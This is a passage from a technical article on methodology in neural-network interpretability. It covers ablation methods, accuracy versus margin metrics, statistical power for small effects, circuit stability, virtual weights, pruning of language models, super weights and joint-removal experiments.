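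The score even depends on whether averaging across prompts comes before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.6. Averaging first gives 1.8 / 2.05, or 88%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 600%, which average to 338%. Miller and colleagues found that calculating the percentages first gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit. They also found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so a reasonable average hid many prompts on which the circuit did not match the model.

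Miller and colleagues found the cause of one disagreement in a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program. The program outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x", and one of the transformer's edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Resampling therefore replaces the edge's signal with an identical copy, and the edge seems to do nothing, but zeroing destroys the signal and the program fails. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by zeroing but searched for it with resampling, so their three search algorithms appeared to miss parts of it. All three recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues used edges throughout and defined the correct circuit by resampling too.

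So an edge can have an effect of exactly zero under resampling even if the program can't run without it. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task. Someone who wants the IOI circuit to include the components that predict that a name comes next should use zeros, while someone who takes that prediction for granted should use means over similar prompts.

These choices matter most when a researcher replaces nearly the whole network. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that when researchers removed the components they had found, using zeros, means or resampled values gave results within seven percentage points of each other. When they kept only those components and replaced the rest, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values. Zeros did better partly because they deleted components that pushed against the answer.

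### Accuracy and margin

Accuracy is how often the correct token has the highest logit. The margin is the correct token's logit minus a rival's. A deletion can shrink the margin a lot without changing which token has the highest logit, in which case accuracy stays the same.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) found this in two of the three models tested, each with about a billion active parameters. In OLMoE, mean-ablating five heads that attend from the end of an IOI prompt to the name of the giver, which is the wrong answer, raised accuracy from 58.6% to 59.2% but reduced the average margin between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. Measured as the fraction of the intact score lost, the effect is −0.01 by accuracy and 0.76 by margin.

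The other case was OLMo 1B on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 32. Ablating five heads that attend to the starting year lowered accuracy by 0.6 points from 99.6%, but it reduced the margin between valid and invalid numbers by 1.98 from about 5.0.

A simple calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose margins follow a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and a deletion lowers all of them by 2. The share of prompts with a positive margin drops from almost 100% to 99.87%. If only two answers are possible, the probability of the right one at the average margin falls from 99.3% to 95.3%, and the loss rises from 0.007 to 0.049 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). We could truthfully report that the deletion lowered accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, lowered the average margin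 by 40%, or made the loss at the average margin seven times larger.

Xu concludes that accuracy is the wrong primary measure for ablation studies in these models. That seems right for studying mechanism, but not for checking whether a model still works after pruning. The margin between the two names also misses some effects. A component that raises both names equally, perhaps because it detects that a name should come next, doesn't change the margin. In OLMoE, the top-ranked word was neither name on about 41% of the prompts, so accuracy there depends on words that the margin doesn't include.

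### Averages over inputs

As in the earlier example of a rare case, a component that lowers the loss by 0.5 nats on one token in 10,000 and has no effect elsewhere lowers the average loss by only 0.00005 nats. Effects of opposite sign can also offset each other in the average. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives a mild example. Removing 20 directions that a group of attention heads uses to write token positions raised the loss by 0.0117 nats on average. The loss rose by 0.028 nats on tokens inside numbers and by 0.002 on punctuation, but fell by 0.006 on tokens that continue a word.

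The effect of an ablation can differ much more sharply between tasks. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, chosen for their importance to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6 percentage points and an arithmetic score by 60.2. A score labelled "GEN" fell by only 1.0. Using means instead of zeros gave losses of 36.3, 55.4 and 1.0, so the choice of task mattered far more here than the choice of replacement. Testing these heads on GEN alone would have given little reason to think they mattered.

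### "Not significant" and "negligible"

On a fixed set of inputs, most ablations give the same number every time. The statistical uncertainty is about how well those inputs represent all the others. If the change in loss has a standard deviation of s from token to token, a 95% confidence interval for its average extends 1.96·s/√n on either side of the estimate, where n is the number of independent tokens. To get a half-width of w, we need

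n = (1.96 · s / w)²

With s = 0.1 nats and a target half-width of w = 0.00001 nats, the required sample is 19,600², or about 384 million tokens. A million tokens would give a half-width of about 0.0002 nats, which is twenty times too wide. A billion tokens, roughly the number used in some measurements on single weights, would give about 0.000006 nats.

This assumes we compare the intact and ablated models on the same tokens. Some tokens are much harder to predict than others, and subtracting the two losses token by token removes most of that variation. If we tested each model on separate text, and losses had a standard deviation of 3 nats, we would need about 690 billion tokens per model for the same precision.

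Neighbouring tokens are also not independent. If documents are 1,000 tokens long and the changes in loss within a document have a correlation of just 0.01, the required number of tokens grows by a factor of 11, to 4.2 billion. But ablating a single weight may change the loss by much less than 0.1 nats on a typical token. With s = 0.001, 38,416 independent tokens are enough. The spread of the changes in loss is therefore as important to report as their average.

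A result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the test was too small to detect the effect. To show that an effect is negligible, we need an equivalence test. We choose the smallest effect size δ that would matter, then test whether the data rule out both effects of δ or more and effects of −δ or less. With a 5% error rate for each of these two tests, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and δ.

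Suppose the limit δ is 0.0001 nats and we measure an effect of 0.00002. With a million tokens, the 95% interval runs from about −0.00018 to 0.00022. It includes zero, so the effect isn't significant, but it also includes values beyond δ, so we haven't shown that the effect is negligible. With 384 million tokens, the interval runs from 0.00001 to 0.00003, which excludes zero and stays within δ, so the effect is both significant and negligible.

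The limit for calling an effect negligible has to depend on the number of components. If deleting all 2.9 million parameters of the one-layer transformer described earlier raised the loss by 5 nats, an equal share would be 0.0000017 nats per parameter. A limit of 0.0001 nats would count a parameter as negligible even if its effect were 58 times that share.

These calculations can fail when effects are rare. If the component matters on only one token in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 independent tokens has a 90% chance of containing none of the tokens it affects. Every measured change in such a sample would be zero, so the estimated spread would also be zero and the confidence interval would contain only zero, which is the wrong value.

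### How stable are the resulting circuits?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much edge effects and circuits vary. In GPT-2 small, they cut each edge on each prompt and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

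A spread of half the mean is tolerable for an average, since 100 independent prompts would bring the standard error down to 5% of the mean. It matters more when a search algorithm turns the averages into a yes-or-no decision about each edge, because a small change in the data can move an edge with a borderline score across the cutoff. Méloux and colleagues resampled their prompts 100 times, with replacement, and reran the whole search each time. They compared the circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 over three models and three tasks, which for two circuits of equal size means that about 72% of the edges in one also appear in the other. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which corresponds to an overlap of 89%.

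Changing the settings of the method could alter the circuit far more. On the year-comparison task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuit had 28 edges under one group of settings and 10 under another, which took medians over the prompts instead of sums and used values from altered prompts instead of means. The reported Jaccard index of 0.086 implies that the two circuits shared only three edges. Yet they were almost equally faithful, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of the prompts.

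Several different circuits might each produce the same behaviour, as we would expect from the cases of redundancy. Méloux and colleagues say their results are consistent with this but don't prove it, because sampling noise and errors in the gradient estimates could also make the circuits differ. Their index also weights every edge equally, so the circuits could share a stable core of strong edges even if their weaker edges keep changing.

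## Are weights with small effects mostly unneeded?

Some weights contribute almost nothing, and some do more harm than good. The best evidence comes from the one-layer transformer mentioned earlier. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026, Transformer Circuits Thread) estimated how much each of its 331 million virtual weights changes its predictions, and found that they could remove the weakest 70% with almost no loss in performance.

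### Virtual weights

The transformer's vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, but its residual stream is only 256 numbers wide. Each input token adds its own list of 256 numbers to the stream, and each possible output token has another list of 256 numbers, used to compute its logit from the stream. The dot product of two such lists is the input token's direct effect on the output token's logit. This is a virtual weight, which the model doesn't store.

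These roughly 16.8 million token-to-logit weights come from only about 2.1 million stored numbers, so training can't set each weight separately. Raising the weight from "IN" to "E" also shifts the weights from "IN" to thousands of other tokens, and some of those shifts are unwanted. Turner and colleagues define interference weights as virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

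Other virtual weights begin or end inside the model. A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a transcoder, a wider replacement for the MLP. Its 4,096 units, called features, tend to have clearer meanings. The researchers passed along the transcoder's errors separately so that the rewritten model's output matched the original's. The total rises to 331 million virtual weights when it includes connections to and from features and those through the four attention heads.

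The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the correct token after "IN" is "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight w that feeds directly into the logit of token j, the formula is

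effectiveness = ½ · w² · E[ s² · p_j · (1 − p_j) ]

Here s is the strength of the source (1 if the input token is present and 0 if it isn't), p_j is the model's probability for token j, and E is the average over text. The result approximates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, given here in nats.

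A large weight can be ineffective if its target is never a plausible next token. A weight of w = 2 to a target with probability p_j = 0.001 has an effectiveness of about 0.002 nats each time the source appears. A weight of w = 1 to a target with p_j = 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105 nats, more than fifty times as much. Other paths through the model keep the probability of "utions" low after "IN", so the weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". The two most effective are those to "T" and "E".

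Helpfulness is the average rise in loss from deleting the weight. It is the single effect from earlier, with the loss as the score. For weights that feed a logit, the change in loss on one token is

Δloss = log(1 − p_j · (1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if j is the correct next token

and the same expression without the final sw if it isn't. With sw = 1 and p_j = 0.3, deleting the weight raises the loss by 0.79 nats when j is correct and lowers it by 0.21 when j is wrong. The weight therefore helps on average only if j is correct more than 21% of the time in such contexts. For "utions" after "IN" the figure is 0%.

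A typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so finding out which effect is larger takes a lot of text. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for every virtual weight using about 537 million tokens, and helpfulness for random samples of weights using a billion tokens.

### How many virtual weights the model needs

The researchers removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text the model had not seen in training.

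| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

The intact model's loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for a model that gives every token the same probability, so training improved the loss by 4.94 nats. Removing 70% of the virtual weights loses about 0.2% of that improvement. If every virtual weight had contributed equally, each would account for 0.000000015 nats. Removing the 232 million weights raised the loss by about a three-hundredth of that per weight, on average. If the model's function were divided evenly among many weights, removing 70% of them would severely damage the model.

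Helpful and harmful weights in the removed group probably didn't cancel out by much. The most effective weight in that group had an effectiveness of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats, so the separate effects of all 232 million add up to at most 0.03 nats, even if we ignore their signs. Backup weights within the group can't explain the small effect of removing it either, because they were removed too, though some of the remaining 30% might have compensated for weights that were removed.

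Weights with small effects can still be useful. In a sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness, 12.7% were dead, and the remaining 40% or so were harmful on average. Many of these averages are too close to zero to trust their sign. But even if we count only the statistically clear cases, tens of percent of the virtual weights are helpful, which means tens of millions of helpful virtual weights in a model with 2.9 million parameters.

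If 47.6% of the weights are helpful, removing 70% of all weights must remove more than a third of the helpful ones, because only 30% of the weights remain. The helpful weights that are removed provide some benefit, but the model performs almost as well without them.

Effective and ineffective weights are also not cleanly separated. The effectiveness of the direct weights from "IN" varies over ten orders of magnitude, and the median is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum, but the histogram shows no separate group of ineffective weights. Helpful and harmful weights are mixed in the middle of the range, and the sampled weights are all helpful only at the top. Any boundary between needed and unneeded weights therefore depends on how much extra loss we are willing to accept.

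The rise of 0.011 nats is also an average, so the loss could have risen much more on a few tokens. The result comes from a single small model, trained on about 98 million tokens, whose loss was still falling when training stopped. With longer training, the model might have used more of the idle connections.

### No parameter edit does the same thing

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that removing one virtual weight "has no counterpart as an edit to the original parameters". The token-to-logit weights form a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which the model builds from lists of 256 numbers. Setting one entry to zero while leaving the others alone would generally require lists of 257 numbers. Editing the list for "IN" instead would change all of its other connections as well.

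So we can't conclude that 70% of the transformer's parameters are unneeded. Each parameter helps set thousands of virtual weights and may be essential to a few of them even if most are worthless. When the researchers kept only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, performance got much worse.

### Pruning ordinary weights

Engineers have been deleting parameters from neural networks since *Optimal Brain Damage*. The standard routine is to alternate between removing weights and retraining the rest, which Tan, Sia and colleagues (2026) trace to 2015 work by Song Han and colleagues in *Post-Training Neural Network Pruning using Graph Curvature*. Pruning small weights and retraining could remove about 90% of the parameters of vision models without hurting accuracy. This result contributed greatly to the impression that most weights in a trained network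 are unneeded.

Retraining a model with billions of parameters is expensive, so researchers looked for ways to avoid it. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* introduced Wanda, a method that scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical strength of its input signal. Wanda removes the lowest-scoring weights and leaves the others unchanged. This makes it a very large ablation, and a cleaner test of what the trained network was using than any method with retraining.

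Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, pruned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, in several ways. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Here are some of their results before any retraining:

| Removed from Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | Average accuracy on eight tests |
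|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.8 | 74.0% |
| Half the weights in each layer, using Wanda | 9.3 | 67.0% |
| Two weights in every group of four, using Wanda | 21.6 | 55.3% |
| 16 of the 32 layers | 599.9 | 35.4% |

Guessing would score about 34% on these tests. The model still works with half of its weights removed, but its loss is about 0.47 nats higher. The two-in-four version removes just as many weights and does far more damage, because it can keep only two weights in each group of four, even when three are important. The damage from removing half of the weights therefore depends heavily on which ones are removed.

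Performance falls apart somewhere beyond 50%. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, compared Wanda with their own method, which removes weights gradually while training the survivors on 524 million tokens. These are the perplexities for LLaMA-2-7B:

| Weights removed | Wanda, no retraining | Gradual removal with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| 70% | 69.91 | 7.52 |
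| 90% | 9,313 | 11.60 |
| 95% | about 14,000 | 13.48 |
| 99% | about 640,000 | 19.67 |

OPT-125M, a much smaller model with 125 million parameters, shows the same pattern. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) reports that removing 80% of its weights with Wanda raised its perplexity from 27.6 to 1,873, while removing 80% with a method that adapts the remaining weights raised it only to 59.

Pruning only by size, smallest weights first, does even worse, giving LLaMA-2-7B a perplexity of about 44,000 at 70%. Jang and colleagues found one reason in OPT-125M, where some parts of the attention layers have smaller weights than others. Ranking weights by size across the whole model removed nearly all the weights in those parts, even though the model needed them. Tan and colleagues describe a similar failure in image classifiers, where magnitude pruning can delete an entire layer. Size is therefore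 an unreliable guide to the effect of small weights, as it was for the large weight from "IN" to "utions", which doesn't have a large effect.

Perplexity also does not reflect some of the damage. When 70% of Qwen3-8B-Base's weights were gradually removed, with retraining, its perplexity rose from 6.93 to 9.00, but its accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 87.6% to 28.1%. At 90% removal, accuracy was 2.4%. In one problem, a worker earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for five hours of overtime. The model with 70% of its weights removed correctly calculated the overtime rate of $12 but added only one hour of it, so it answered $412 instead of $460.

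Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, found a similar lag in models with eight billion parameters. Removing two of every four weights and storing the rest at low precision made the models unusable until they were retrained. Perplexity then recovered within 250 million tokens, but GSM8K accuracy stalled far below that of a model with thirteen times as much retraining. Checking only perplexity would therefore have missed the remaining loss in reasoning. Reasoning can recover, as one retrained model was on par with its unpruned counterpart.

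### Why recovery doesn't show that a weight was idle

A language model can recover through retraining even when the removed weights mattered, so the retrained column of the table is weak evidence that 90% of the weights did very little. Xu and colleagues trained their own copy of the Llama architecture on 200 billion tokens, then cut about half of its parameters by narrowing every layer. Perplexity rose from 9.0 to 36,761, and average accuracy fell from 68.6% to 33.5%, which is no better than guessing. After training on another 50 billion tokens, the narrowed model had a perplexity of 9.01 and an accuracy of 66.3%.

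The intact model clearly relied on the removed parts. Retraining then adjusted the remaining parameters to replace what those parts did. As with Optimal Brain Surgeon, a test that lets the other weights adjust shows only whether the network can replace what it lost.

Xu and colleagues also trained networks of the same narrowed shape from random weights. After 50 billion tokens, these networks reached a perplexity of 11.17. After 250 billion, as many as the pruned model and its parent had used in total, they reached 8.69 and slightly outperformed the pruned model. So a network of that size can learn to perform as well without ever having had the deleted parts. When the researchers cut the model from 32 layers to two, starting from the remaining layers' weights was no better on average than starting from random ones.

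The surviving weights do seem to matter when pruning removes individual weights instead of whole units. When the researchers used Wanda to remove half of the weights and then retrained the network, it reached a perplexity of 8.37, compared with 8.57 for the same sparse network trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens. They think the surviving values preserve knowledge that extra training doesn't easily replace. That is plausible, though the difference is small and sparse networks are known to be hard to train from random values. Either way, the comparison is evidence about the weights that stayed, so we have to look at the damage before retraining to find out whether the deleted weights were in use.

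### Super weights

Some individual weights have large effects. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing a single parameter, which they call a super weight, can raise a language model's perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. According to Apple's *The Super Weight*, Llama-7B has just one, and without it the model can't produce meaningful text. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, does far less damage.

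*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the experiment in five models, using the positions Yu and colleagues had identified. ARC-Easy questions have four choices, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
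| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

They also tried five other models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-9B, found no measurable effect, and argue that the phenomenon is therefore not universal. But for these models they zeroed the two largest weights, whereas Yu and colleagues had looked for weights that cause extreme spikes in activation. Size was already known to be a poor guide to which weights are super weights, so the null results don't show that those five models lack them.

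The damage may also be weaker evidence than it seems that a super weight carries information. Subramanian and colleagues connect super weights to "massive activations", very large values that stay the same whatever the input. If a super weight mainly supplies such a constant, zeroing it would put the rest of the network in a state that never occurred in training, as zeroing the registers did in the vision transformer. The weight would be indispensable even though it carried almost no information about the current text.

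Larger components can be critical in the same way. Some language models divide each MLP into many "experts" and use only a few for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of these experts are pivotal to the models' output.

Since single weights can have enormous effects, a small effect is evidence about the weight tested but little evidence about the others. OLMo-1B has 1.28 billion parameters, and deleting just two of them in the experiment was enough to wreck the model. A researcher who deleted a million randomly chosen weights, one at a time, would have about a 0.16% chance of hitting either of those two.

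## What happens when many weak components are removed together?

To test whether components with small individual effects have a large combined effect, researchers remove them together. They compare the damage with the sum of the individual effects and with the damage from removing an equally large random group. In one joint test, removing 70% of a small transformer's virtual weights did little damage to the model. In other networks, removing weak components together has destroyed the behaviour being studied.

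### How to read a joint effect

For a set T, we can write the comparison with the sum as a ratio:

R(T) = E(T) / Σ_j e_j

where the sum runs over the components in T. The ratio is unreliable when the sum is close to zero, as it often is for weak components. For the copies and the threshold described earlier, the sum is exactly zero and the ratio has no value at all. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), which ablates medical language models, warns against comparing such ratios between models for this reason. It's safer to report the joint effect and the sum as well.

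| Joint effect | What it supports | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero, like the single effects | The set is unneeded while the rest of the network works | A backup outside the set, or cancellation inside it |
| Close to the sum | Each component contributes its own share | Interactions of opposite sign that offset each other |
| Well above the sum | Backups inside the set, or a threshold | A score that hides small losses |
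| Below the sum | Components in series, where one deletion already breaks the path | A score that has hit its floor |
| Below the largest single effect | One component does harm when another is missing | Noise, if the difference is small |

Accuracy can barely change when a deletion shrinks the correct answer's margin but leaves most answers correct. In the earlier example, the margin follows a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. If three heads each add 2 to every margin, deleting one lowers accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, deleting two by 16, and deleting all three by 84. The joint effect is about 200 times the sum of the three individual effects, even though the heads' contributions simply add together and no head backs up another. The average margin falls by 2, 4 and 6, in proportion to the number of heads deleted.

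Experiments need random sets as a control because removing a thousand components may break a network whichever ones are chosen, especially if the replacement values are unlike those the network normally produces. But if most components are idle, removing nearly any deliberately chosen set will do more damage than removing a random one. A stricter control uses components of the same kind and from the same layers as the chosen set.

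A large circuit has too many subsets to test them all. A circuit with 13 edges has 78 pairs and 8,192 subsets, while one with 400 edges has 79,800 pairs and more than 10^120 subsets. The 26 attention heads in the published IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, and "Interpretability in the Wild", the paper that introduced the circuit, tested only a sample of them.

Geneticists face a similar problem when they disable two genes. *Cooperative interaction of BMP signalling and Foxn1 gene dosage* reports that mice missing one copy of the gene Foxn1 showed no change on a measure of thymus function. Adding a gene that interferes with a signalling pathway lowered the measure less than tenfold, but the two changes together lowered it more than a thousandfold. The researchers concluded that the two act mainly through parallel pathways. *Genetic Evidence for Roles of Yeast Mitotic Cyclins at Single-Stranded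 Gaps* explains that when a double deletion does less damage than expected, geneticists usually conclude instead that both genes belong to one pathway.

Geneticists often multiply the single effects instead of adding them to get the expected damage, so a 20-fold effect and a 10-fold effect should combine into a 200-fold one. *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* reports that this product rule predicts double mutants better than the alternatives considered. The choice matters for neural networks too. If deleting each of 100 components removes 1% of whatever signal is left, deleting all of them removes 63% of the signal. The combined effect is then 0.63 times the sum of the single effects, even though each deletion has the same proportional effect whatever else is missing.

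### Circuit Condensation

Senthil Kumar ran several joint tests on the same circuits, but mostly on models whose behaviour had first been changed by training. The method, Circuit Condensation, adds an adapter (a small group of trainable weights) to an ordinary language model and keeps the original weights fixed. Each round uses gradients to estimate how much each edge matters, cuts the weakest edges (30% of them at first), and trains the adapter until the model reproduces its original output through the remaining edges. If task accuracy falls by more than 0.05 or perplexity on a separate mix of text rises by more than 5%, the method undoes the round and tries a smaller cut.

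The experiments covered eight models and four tasks. Besides IOI, the tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, continuing a repeated pair of words ("induction"), and filling in the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function ("docstring"). Three random seeds for each combination of model and task gave 96 runs. The circuits had between 3 and 1,976 edges. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit was smaller than the one the strongest standard method found in the unmodified model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Running the same search without training the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32.

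Senthil Kumar tested whether each adapted model needed its condensed circuit by cutting the entire circuit and leaving every other edge open. The control was to cut the same number of random edges instead. The last column gives the share of the circuit's edges that lowered accuracy by at least 0.05 when cut alone. All figures are medians.

| Task | Intact | Circuit cut | Random edges cut | Edges that matter alone |
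|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 15% |
| Agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 4% |
| Induction | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 12% |
| Docstring | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 3% |

Chance is 0.50 on IOI, so cutting the circuit removed nearly all of the model's ability to choose the right name, and the edges left open couldn't make up for the loss. Chance is also 0.50 on agreement, where the model did much worse than guessing. A cut edge carries its value from a partner prompt whose noun has the opposite number, so the cuts push the model towards the wrong verb, and this spoofing accounts for part of the joint effect.

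A different control shows that the choice of heads matters. When Senthil Kumar replaced each selected head that fed the final output with another head from the same layer, 30 of the 32 circuits did no better than chance.

The IOI row doesn't show that the edges interact strongly, even though only 15% of them matter alone and the whole set is essential. GPT-2's condensed IOI circuit has 58 edges. If 15% of them, about nine edges, each cause a loss of at least 0.05, their separate losses add up to at least 0.45, which is close to the typical joint loss of 0.47. The other edges could also have losses of up to 0.05 each. We can't compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects, because counting the edges above a cutoff discards the size of each edge's loss.

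In the unmodified models, the median share of edges that mattered when removed alone was 0%. These models' circuits were as accurate as the condensed ones but usually much larger. If a circuit of 416 edges divided a loss of 0.47 equally, each edge would account for 0.0011. The single-edge tests used 96 prompts, so they could not detect a loss smaller than about 0.01. We would therefore expect a result of 0% whether the edges each contribute a little, have backups or do nothing. Removing the whole circuit might have distinguished these cases, but Senthil Kumar reports that test only for the adapted models.

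The paper also doesn't specify whether the rest of the network was open during the single-edge tests. Edges outside the circuit could take over from the cut edge only if the rest of the network was open, so more edges would appear essential if it was closed.

The exhaustive subset tests closed every edge outside the subset to check whether a few edges could perform the task alone. Nineteen condensed circuits had 13 edges or fewer, few enough to try all 5,952 subsets. Eleven contained no smaller subset that still performed the task. Seven of the other eight had one to three removable edges, and in the eighth the method had kept 12 edges when 3 were enough. Judging by the reported sizes, 17 of the 19 circuits came from the two Gemma models, so these results provide little evidence about the other six models. None of the agreement circuits were small enough to test, nor were any of the matched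 circuits from the unmodified models, the smallest of which had 68 edges.

Senthil Kumar ran 169,476 pairwise ablations over 48 runs and compared each joint effect with the sum of the two single effects. Every circuit had at least one interacting pair, and the median number of interacting partners per edge was 7.4. In 87% of the strong pair effects, the joint loss was smaller than the sum. This isn't surprising in circuits with so little redundancy. If cutting any edge of a three-edge circuit reduces its accuracy from 0.90 to zero, two single losses sum to 1.8, but the joint loss can't exceed 0.90. The other 13% could reveal backups or shared work that the single ablations missed.

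These results show that a condensed circuit carries the behaviour in the adapted model. The evidence that the original model also used those edges is less direct. Circuits found in the original model by a standard method contained a median of 100% of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8% of a random set. The original model seems to have relied on these edges along with many others. But the adapter changed what the edges carry, so the overlap doesn't show that they had the same function in the original model.

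### Joint effects in unmodified models

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) provides some of the missing evidence from models without an adapter. It studies vision-language models on examples where the image conflicts with the model's prior knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, the researchers found 21 heads that promote the answer from prior knowledge, and deleting all 21 together changed the model's answer on some examples. For 85.5% of those examples, no single deletion changed the answer.

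The paper describes this as redundancy, but its other measurements suggest that each head contributes part of the effect. Deleting one head still lowered the margin of the prior answer by 0.2 to 1.7 points. As in the example with three heads, many modest contributions can together change the answer even if none can do so alone. In PaliGemma 3B, a smaller model, one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. The same kind of behaviour can therefore depend mainly on one head in one model and be spread across many heads in another.

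Networks of the same design can react very differently to joint removal. In *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, Ye (2026) removed small groups of components from small transformers trained to sort or reverse lists of numbers. Each transformer had 20 components (16 attention heads and four MLPs). Ye ranked the components in two ways, by gradient size and by the accuracy lost under mean ablation. Ye called components that ranked much higher by gradient than by ablation "Gradient Bloats" and those with the reverse pattern "Hidden Heroes."

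In one sorting model, removing two Bloats together raised accuracy on lists longer than those in training from 65.0% to 68.5%, while removing two Heroes lowered it to 33.0%. In one reversing model, removing two Bloats lowered accuracy on longer lists from 35.5% to 8.5%.

Ye doesn't report the effect of ablating each of those two Bloats alone, so we can't tell whether the joint loss of 27 points is larger than the sum of their single effects. We also can't infer from the label that those effects are small, because a component counts as a Bloat if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, and its single effect may still be sizeable.

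The results also varied among models trained on the same task. When Ye removed two to four Bloats from each of nine sorting models, accuracy on lists of the lengths used in training fell by an average of 2.9 points. This average doesn't describe any of the models well, because five improved and one lost 39 points.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compares joint effects with the sum of single effects for heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. It measures each effect as the KL divergence from the intact model's output. Removing the ten most influential heads together produced 0.96 times the sum for one type of sycophancy, and between 1.27 and 1.48 times the sum for two others. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so removing ten heads with equal effects in the same direction could produce ten times the sum. A ratio near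 1 suggests that these heads mostly change the output in different ways, unless the effect had already levelled off.

### Removing seven of eight experts

Joint removal can also do little harm. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, examined OLMoE, a language model in which each of 16 layers has 64 experts and uses eight of them for each token. They chose one token and one layer, then deleted the active experts one after another, beginning with those that the layer weighted most heavily. They did this at 500 token positions for each layer tested. These are the average rises in loss, in nats:

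| Experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.028 | 0.068 | 0.020 | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

In the five earlier layers tested, removing seven experts worsened predictions by at most 0.083 nats on average. The effect of removing one expert from these layers was small, and it stayed small when most of the others were removed too. Engmann and colleagues use this to explain why pruning methods can succeed with poor measures of importance, because a method doesn't need to choose well if nearly any choice is harmless. In 60 tests across three models, none of four common statistics, such as how often a model uses an expert, reliably predicted which of a token's active experts mattered more.

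At layer 15, the last layer, the loss reached 0.431 nats. It rose quite steadily, with the first removal adding 0.082 nats and each later one adding between 0.03 and 0.08, although Engmann and colleagues describe the layer as breaking when the second expert is removed. The steady rise looks more like experts making separate contributions than like a reserve that suddenly runs out.

A few tokens were also affected far more than average. With seven experts removed at layer 0, the median change was zero, but 5% of tokens lost at least 0.433 nats, which cuts the probability of the correct next token by about a third. At layer 15, the median was still below 0.02 nats, but the worst-affected 5% lost at least 2.633 nats, a fourteenfold drop in that probability.

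These tests support the claim that most tokens can do without most of one early or middle layer's expert output when the rest of the model is intact. They don't show that the model could lose seven-eighths of its active experts everywhere, because each deletion affected only one layer at one token position. The residual stream still carried what earlier layers had written, and later layers and other tokens still had all their experts. Any of these might have made up for the missing experts.

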